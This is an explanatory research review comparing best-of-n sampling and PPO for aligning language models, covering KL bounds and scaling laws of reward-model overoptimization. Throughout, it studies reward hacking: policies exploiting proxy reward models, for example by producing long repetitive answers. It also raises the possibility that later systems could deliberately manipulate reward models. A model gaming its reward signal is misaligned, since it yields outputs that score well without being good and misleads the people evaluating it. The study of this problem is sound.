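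*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a cruder limit that doesn't depend on the shape. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a policy with a KL divergence of $D$ can raise the average reward by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$. For best-of-4 this is 56% of the full range. From n = 20 onward the limit exceeds the range, so it adds no constraint.

**An imperfect reward model.** Gui and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measure success with the same reward that picks the answers. Aminian and colleagues stress that in practice the reward is a learned proxy, so best-of-n's performance depends on the proxy's quality. Sriraman and Block (2026) analyze this case in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure the proxy's error as the share of pairs of answers sampled from the reference policy that it ranks in the wrong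 order, and compare best-of-n's true win rate with that of some better policy.

Two terms bound the shortfall, up to logarithmic factors. One shrinks as n grows, because more samples give the reference policy more chances to produce an answer as good as the better policy's. The other is n times the proxy's error, because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and so in the worst case magnifies rare ranking mistakes by the same factor. Sriraman and Block prove that when n is tuned to balance the two terms, no method that uses only samples and proxy scores can have a substantially better guarantee than best-of-n. They contrast this result with an earlier analysis that found best-of-n suboptimal for average true reward.

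This guarantee is too weak to explain WebGPT's success. At n = 64, the second term is harmless only if the proxy misorders far fewer than 1 in 64 pairs (1.6%). Reward models trained on human comparisons disagree with the labels much more often than that, although some of the disagreement comes from noise in the labels. The errors of WebGPT's reward model were evidently less damaging than the worst case, but measuring the damage for a given reward model requires an experiment.

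KL divergence is also an incomplete measure of how much a policy has changed. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preference data in several ways and found large differences in answer length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. Some models nearly doubled the average length to reach win rates that others reached with little change in length.

### Estimating the result for every n from one set of samples

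To measure how quality changes with n, an experimenter could run best-of-64 many times, have each winner judged, and average the results. This is wasteful because each run uses 64 answers to produce one winner, and the experimenter then has to start again for best-of-16. Nakano and colleagues describe a much more efficient method in an appendix to the WebGPT paper.

Draw N answers to a question once, with N at least as large as n. Every subset of n answers is a fair run of best-of-n, so average the results over all the subsets. There is no need to list them. Sort the answers from lowest to highest by the original reward model's score. The answer in position $i$ wins a subset exactly when the other $n-1$ members come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so its weight in the average is

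$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. From lowest to highest ranked, the answers win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The table below applies the method to four invented answers, using a validation reward model to judge them.

| Position by original score | Validation score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
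|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.8 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated quality** | | **0.65** | **0.85** | **0.88** | **0.80** |

In this example, quality rises up to n = 3 and then falls, because the answer that the original reward model scores highest gets only the second-highest score from the validation model. Four answers to one question are too few for a reliable estimate, so Nakano and colleagues average over many questions.

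The estimator is unbiased, so on average it gives the same result as running best-of-n repeatedly. It is noisy when n is close to N, because at n = N the whole estimate depends on one answer. The judge also has to be different from the reward model that picks the winners, because that model's score for the winner can only go up, on average, as n increases. A validation reward model partly solves this. Nakano and colleagues expected its scores to become too optimistic at large enough n, because it was trained on the same kind of data and can share some of the original model's mistakes.

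## What happens to true quality as each method pushes harder?

Measuring how quality changes with n would take a great many human comparisons at each point on the curve, because neighboring points differ only slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people. The experiment treated this model's score, called the gold reward, as the true quality. Smaller reward models trained on its choices supplied the proxy reward. With both best-of-n and PPO, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

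### A large reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues used the setup of InstructGPT, OpenAI's project from earlier in 2022 to make GPT-3 follow written instructions. The prompts cover many kinds of task, and the model answers without browsing the web. The reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers, and InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model scored them as the gold model. Gao and colleagues always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They also tried picking the winner at random, but this gave noisier results. They collected 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for validation.

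Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, which recorded which answer won each comparison but not the gold scores. They optimized the same proxies with best-of-n and PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. For best-of-n, they used the subset-averaging estimator from WebGPT's appendix and the standard formula for KL divergence. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the reference policy's average answer.

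One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12M-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model can also make mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge.

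### The two laws

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the reference policy as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and found that the average gold reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The bracketed term is the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-n it starts at $\alpha$ and falls linearly with $d$, while for reinforcement learning it falls with the logarithm of $d$, so each further unit of distance reduces it by less. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy.

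The square root is there because a small change to a policy produces a KL divergence proportional to the square of the change. It also makes the limit on possible gain a straight line in $d$ if the gold scores of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under that assumption, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a standard inequality to show that a policy with KL divergence $K$ can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, or about $1.4\,\sigma d$. This limit holds even with a perfect reward model. With an imperfect one, the curve bends away from the line and eventually turns down.

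Gao and colleagues found the laws by fitting formulas to their data, without a theory that predicts them. The reinforcement learning law can't be right for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes the slope but made much worse predictions at larger distances. Replacing $\log d$ with a power of $d$ adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the result was close to a logarithm anyway.

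### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(One caption in the paper labels $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

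The table below works through an example with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.42$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning. I invented these coefficients only to produce curves with roughly the right relationship, and they don't come from the paper's fits.

| KL divergence (nats) | n for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
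|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3.17 | 64 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 4 | about 150 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 | 0.85 |
| 37 | out of reach | | 0.91 (peak) |

The best-of-n curve is flat near its peak. The law always gives three-quarters of the maximum gain at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence. In the example, that is one nat, or about six samples, so going from six samples to 150 adds only the last quarter of the gain.

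The two laws differ more beyond the peak. At four times the KL divergence where its gain peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain over the reference policy. At the same multiple of its own peak's KL divergence, reinforcement learning still has 61% of its maximum gain, whatever the coefficients.

### Testing the laws

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new data agreed well with the law. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the law to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

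They had less success fitting the proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to $d$ for both methods. A straight line didn't fit the best-of-n scores well, and their fits underestimated the proxy reward at large distances.

Later evidence supports a rise and fall in true quality more clearly than it supports separate formulas for the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning law.

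### Larger reward models

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards under both methods. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, so only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew.

A small drop in $\beta$ can matter a lot because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. If $\beta$ falls from 0.15 to 0.14 in the invented example, the peak moves from 37 to 55 nats, and its height rises from 0.91 to 1.03.

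A proxy can usefully be larger than the policy it trains. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this in creative writing, with a 32B gold model trained on Reddit votes. The proxies were language models that read two stories and wrote a verdict, and the policy learned from those verdicts through online DPO, which updates it directly on pairs of its own answers. A 4B policy did best with the largest proxy, at 14B, reaching a peak Elo rating of 1,719 by the gold model's judgments, compared with 1,488 for a 4B proxy of the same type. But among proxies that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one.

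### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them brought almost no gain. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, but that result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to the setup.

The proxies trained on small datasets failed because they had too little data, not because they had too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over. The validation loss fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and the gold reward didn't improve. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a much better gold reward.

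Beyond the threshold, more data kept helping, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the coefficients changed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a formula for the height of the peak. It used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons $M$, it recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but under either curve the returns to more comparisons diminish steeply.

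*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also derives a rule for how hard to optimize, under which the KL divergence should grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Since best-of-n's KL divergence grows with $\log n$, the useful number of samples should grow at most roughly in proportion to $M$. The rule comes from an idealized model with bell-curve rewards, and the experiments did not train any policies.

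All of these comparisons were in place before optimization began. In practice, a developer can pause partway, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

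$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of the new reward models. In the invented example, splitting the run up to the peak into two rounds would add 0.63 to a gold reward of 0.91. That is a large gain to expect from one retraining, and it depends entirely on the two assumptions, which Gao and colleagues did not test. They expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short.

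### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2B policy with a 6B one and saw no sign that the more capable policy found the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The 6B policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for both policies.

Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern in some of their runs. With a 4B proxy that reasoned before its verdict, their 8B policy peaked at around step 130 and their 4B policy at around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. With a proxy that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues measured training steps instead of KL divergence, so their results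 don't directly contradict the 2022 finding. But they suggest that a stopping point chosen for a small policy may not suit a larger one.

### Comparing the two methods directly

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimize. This is partly because best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with $\log n$, while PPO's, without a KL penalty, grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized.

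"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore also plots gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods directly increase. The two methods look much more alike there. PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so at first it needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n to achieve the same true quality. It later reaches a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n does.

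Best-of-n gives better answers for a modest increase in proxy reward, but PPO reaches the highest gold reward if someone stops it at the right moment. This is compatible with WebGPT's result, which compared one point on each curve (n = 64 for best-of-n and about 12 nats for PPO). The gold model made it possible to locate each peak exactly, but a developer with only slow, noisy human evaluations would have more trouble finding PPO's peak.

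*GRAM* (2025) provides some later support for PPO's larger initial gap. The paper, which introduced a reward model built on a generative language model, compared both methods on general instructions and found that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the learned reward more than best-of-n did.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy stop drifting sooner, leaving it partway along the same gold-reward curve, just as stopping the run early would have. If this held for WebGPT, which used a weak penalty and also stopped its runs early, the penalty probably contributed little.

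PPO's cap on the size of each update also slows drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues couldn't explain why, and they warned that the finding might be sensitive to training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit the early-stopping account. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but left the final gold reward significantly worse. Stopping a policy well before its peak would produce the same pattern.

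Lambert disagrees, writing that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested "reference resets", in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference for the penalty. Resets gave a higher gold reward than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. More training steps between resets improved the trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward. If a penalty only affected when a run stops, its design shouldn't change that trade-off, so the 2022 result may apply only to simple penalties that keep the original reference.

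### How well the results carry over

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with openly available models: a 1.4B policy, proxies of 7M to 1.3B parameters, and a 7B gold model trained on human preferences. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also reversed 25% of the labels. With these noisy labels, best-of-n overoptimized within their limit of n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), but with clean labels they found the decline in true quality hard to observe. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

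The two methods also failed in different ways. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then said repeatedly that it was "a major hub" for various airlines. Best-of-n gave a short answer but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. Coste and colleagues took the long, repetitive PPO answers as a sign that the reward model had learned to favor length regardless of content.

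A gold model is only a substitute for human judgment. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues say that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. The proxy and gold models are both GPT-3 models, so they may share blind spots. An answer that exploits a shared blind spot gets a high score from both, and the experiment counts it as a real improvement. If the proxy were identical to the gold model, the experiment would measure no overoptimization, however bad the answers were.

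The method also leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as in WebGPT, where labelers may favor references that are convincing but misleading.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, so other settings might give different trends, including in the comparison with best-of-n. All the reported results come from InstructGPT's prompts. In a footnote, they mention "visually similar results" on WebGPT's environment but give no numbers, which is only modest evidence that the same curves apply there. Researchers have since tested a wider range of models with the gold-model method, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes as widely used, but most of these later experiments still rely on a model as the judge.

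The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought that later systems might be able to, and warned that their laws could then no longer hold.

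## How have other studies used best-of-n as a baseline, and do they agree with WebGPT?

Other studies only partly agree with WebGPT. Best-of-n also beat reinforcement learning in a similar question-answering system from DeepMind. But for general instructions, human judges preferred PPO, and an earlier OpenAI study of summaries found the two methods about equal. Researchers have also used best-of-n to test reward models with little compute.

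### Summaries before WebGPT

Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods in 2020 on summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. For best-of-n, they sampled summaries from a supervised 1.3B model and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. For PPO, they varied the KL coefficient to get policies with different average scores. When the two methods reached the same average score, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy had moved farther from the reference policy. They report this result in an appendix, without figures.

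PPO may have needed three to four times the KL divergence of best-of-n to reach the same quality, based on the paper's training data. Labelers made 752 comparisons between best-of-8 (1.2 nats) and a PPO policy at 3.8 nats, 218 between best-of-64 (3.2 nats) and PPO at 9.4 nats, and 216 between best-of-512 (5.2 nats) and PPO at 19 nats. The estimate assumes that Stiennon and colleagues paired these policies because their average scores were similar, which is a guess.

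This doesn't contradict WebGPT, because Nakano and colleagues didn't compare the two methods at the same average score. Best-of-64 may have won simply because its average score was higher.

Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to compare scoring rules. They picked summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, and by several learned reward models, with n up to 2,048. Human preference peaked at a smaller n under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Best-of-n suits this kind of test because it requires no training and uses only the ranking of the answers. Doubling every score would not change which answers best-of-n picks, but it would halve the effective strength of the KL penalty under PPO.

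### GopherCite: a similar task at DeepMind

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280B model that supports its answers with exact quotes from web pages. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search and reads the pages that come back, whereas WebGPT browsed the web. For best-of-n, each sample used one of these pages, so the reward model could select between sources as well as wordings.

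The reward model had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the policy's size, and was trained on about 33,000 comparisons, most of them made by human raters. Reinforcement learning used A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO, again with a KL penalty.

Human raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote was enough to support it. The table gives the share of answers that met both standards for short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and explanatory questions from ELI5.

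| Questions | Supervised model, one answer | Reinforcement learning, one answer | Supervised model, best-of-64 | Reinforcement learning plus best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (115) | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% (n = 64) |
| ELI5 (121) | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% (n = 16) |

As in WebGPT, best-of-64 improved on the supervised model much more than reinforcement learning did. Its gain was about three times as large on Natural Questions and twice as large on ELI5.

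The results for combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n are less clear. Menick and colleagues write that reinforcement learning does worse than supervised training once both use best-of-n, and they cite WebGPT for the same finding. Their figures support this only for Natural Questions. On ELI5, which supplied most of WebGPT's questions, the reinforcement learning model did better at every n they tried.

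These differences come to about six questions on one dataset and eleven on the other, and the 90% confidence intervals extend around 7 points either way. Menick and colleagues also chose n = 64 and n = 16 for their headline systems because those values had done best in their tests, which slightly inflates both systems' scores. In a separate evaluation, raters preferred best-of-64 answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 42.9% of the time for the reinforcement learning model and 41.7% for the supervised model. These rates are nearly equal, which is closer to what WebGPT found.

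Menick and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weaker result on Natural Questions. Reinforcement learning made the model's answers less varied, so sampling many of them was less useful. The training also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. The second reason better explains why results differed between the two datasets, since less variety would presumably have hurt performance on both.

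Raters approved some answers that weren't true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The instructions told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, but their comments suggest that they accepted some claims they could see weren't literally true. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the Red Bull answer.

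### AlpacaFarm: human judges prefer PPO

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the opposite order from WebGPT for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 7B on 10,000 demonstrations of following instructions, and crowdworkers compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. They trained a reward model of the same size on these comparisons and optimized against it in several ways. For 805 new instructions, crowdworkers then compared each system's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

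PPO won 55.1% of these comparisons, best-of-n won 50.7%, and the starting model won 44.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of a little under two points, so PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-n is only suggestive. The value of n is also unclear. The main results table lists the best-of-n system as best-of-1024, but a later table gives the same 51% for best-of-16.

If preferences are consistent, as in the earlier estimates for WebGPT, these win rates correspond to log-odds gains over the starting model of 0.43 for PPO and 0.26 for best-of-n. In WebGPT, the gains were 0.32 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-n. PPO therefore helped about as much in both studies, and most of the disagreement comes from how much best-of-n helped.

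PPO may have benefited from better tuning in Dubois and colleagues' study than in WebGPT. Dubois and colleagues built a simulator that replaces human judges with language models at about a fiftieth of the cost, and they tuned each method in it before training on human comparisons. The WebGPT team could run few human evaluations for tuning.

Answer length also complicates the comparison, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, best-of-16's averaged 570, and PPO's were longer still. The crowdworkers gave the 7B PPO model a higher win rate than ChatGPT, which Dubois and colleagues had told to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. They attribute that result to length, so some of PPO's lead over best-of-n may also be due to length.

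The simulator also showed that the winner can depend on how consistent the labels are. Dubois and colleagues first used GPT-4 with a single prompt as the judge. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but it was much more consistent. A single GPT-4 judgment differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human judges. Dubois and colleagues then built a noisier judge from 13 combinations of models and prompts, and reversed a quarter of its training labels at random.

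With human labels or the noisier simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. With GPT-4's consistent labels, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. A researcher relying on the single GPT-4 judge would have picked the wrong method for human labels and optimized it for too long.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails under heavy optimization. Coste and colleagues saw a similar difference between noisy and clean labels under best-of-n.

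### Testing ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues used best-of-n and PPO to test a possible remedy. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. One was the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, used the lowest of the five scores. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

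$$R(x,y) = \text{mean of the five scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the five scores}.$$

For example, suppose all five models give one answer a score of 1.0 and give another answer 3.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The second answer has the higher mean, 1.3, only because one model scored it 3.0. Its lowest score is 0.8, and its uncertainty-weighted score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.94, so the other two rules choose the first answer.

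Under best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, as expected if one badly mistaken model can pull up the average.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which did reduce quality.

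The difference probably arises because best-of-n chooses among answers that the reference policy already writes, while PPO can move the policy toward answers on which all five reward models are wrong. The PPO runs also moved much farther from the reference policy, in some cases beyond 150 nats, versus 8.4 for best-of-n, although Coste and colleagues calculated the two figures differently. A remedy that works under best-of-n may therefore not be enough on its own under PPO.

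Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also studied ensembles and stated a more cautious conclusion in their title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Such mistakes are likely when the members start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data, as they did in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

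*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without an explicit reward model.

### Does best-of-n predict how a reward model will do under PPO?

Using best-of-n as a test bed makes sense only if a reward model that does badly under best-of-n also tends to do badly under reinforcement learning. Kim, Kang and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025). They also used best-of-n to check whether reward model benchmarks measure anything useful.

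They took 14 publicly available reward models and tested them on high-school mathematics problems, where an answer is simply right or wrong. This removes the need for a gold model, though they repeated the analysis with one. For each of 500 problems, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions. Kim and colleagues then plotted the proxy reward and the true reward of the selected solution as n grew, and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law to both. Calling the fitted true-reward curve $f$ and the fitted proxy curve $g$, they defined the "degree of overoptimization" as

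$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(d) - g(d)|\, dd}{\int_0^k f(d)\, dd},$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ is the largest distance tested. A value of zero means that the two curves coincide.

This is broader than the usual notion of overoptimization, because $\gamma$ can be large before true quality begins to fall. The invented best-of-n curve from earlier, $f(d) = d(0.8 - 0.2d)$, peaks at $d = 2$. If the proxy reward keeps rising along the line $g(d) = 0.8d$, then $\gamma$ measured up to the peak is 0.5, even though true quality has risen the whole way.

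Kim and colleagues found that reward models with a lower $\gamma$ gave better results under both best-of-64 and PPO. They report a strong relationship between $\gamma$ and accuracy under best-of-64. Under PPO, $\gamma$ explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy between reward models ($r^2 > 0.7$).

The best-of-64 result on the original 500 problems follows partly from how $\gamma$ is defined, since accuracy at n = 64 is close to being one point on the curve that determines it. The PPO result is better evidence, as is a best-of-64 test on a separate set of college entrance exam problems. But the PPO correlation is imprecise, because limited compute allowed only nine or ten reward models to be tested with each policy.

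Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model took more than 500,000 scored solutions, so Kim and colleagues looked for a benchmark that would predict it with less computation. Such benchmarks test whether a reward model scores correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ three of them explained when the policy was a 7B mathematics model.

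| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Variation in γ explained |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 3% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 94% |

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses the first design. Its human-written solutions often skipped steps and were much shorter than the incorrect ones, so a reward model could distinguish the two by length without checking the mathematics. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the GPT-4o versions.

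The designs that best predicted $\gamma$ weren't the best at predicting PPO results. A design that explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO accuracy, while another explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks, and recommend using $\gamma$ as a check rather than a target.

The benchmark's predictions also depended on how it counted successes. Giving credit only when a correct solution outscored every incorrect one predicted best-of-n results well, but averaging over all pairs of correct and incorrect solutions worked better for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-n needs the right answer to score highest, while PPO also learns from the scores of ordinary answers. A reward model can therefore suit one method better than the other.

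There is less evidence outside mathematics, and all of it comes from best-of-16. Across nine reward models, a benchmark using three correct and three incorrect answers from various models predicted best-of-16 performance better than RewardBench did on both programming and safety. On safety, though, the benchmark ranked the reward models with only moderate accuracy, and the linear relationship between its scores and best-of-16 performance was not significant.

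### How much optimization can a set of comparisons support?

All these studies tested existing reward models or ones trained on a few fixed datasets. A developer also needs to know how far to optimize after collecting a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses this with a theorem and the best-of-n experiments described earlier.

The theorem considers a large collection of possible answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. Only some answers are relevant to any one question. A policy sees the results of the comparisons and then picks an answer. Its average gain over the reference policy, $\Delta$, is at most

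$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the KL budget in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the probability that an answer is relevant to the question. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit, so either the KL budget or the data can be the limiting factor.

The first term gives the familiar limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which holds even with a perfect reward model. The second comes from counting answers, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the question. The policy has no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Even with the exact rewards of those relevant answers, the policy could do no better than pick the best. The largest of $N$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most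 $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer.

Suppose that $\sigma = 1$, $M = 20{,}000$ and $p = 0.1$. With a budget of 2 nats, the gain is at most 2 standard deviations. This limit rises with the budget until $K = \log(4{,}001)$, or 8.3 nats, and then stays at 4.1. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum only to 4.6.

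The full rule mentioned earlier is therefore to let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever $p$ is.

The advice is much less useful for choosing an initial budget. Nobody can readily measure $p$ for a real dataset, since it is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one question carry over to others. Even with $p$ known, the theory leaves a wide range of possible budgets. To show that gains of roughly this size are possible, the paper constructs a dataset that compares every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers. In the example, the set has 200 answers, of which about 20 are relevant to a given question, and choosing the best of those 20 uses only about 3 nats. For best-of-n, 3 nats corresponds to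 roughly 54 samples and 8.3 nats to about 11,000.

The theorem also gives a maximum that stops rising, which doesn't imply a decline. A policy that used the comparisons perfectly could stay at that maximum, but real policies can fall below it because they are optimized against an imperfect reward model.

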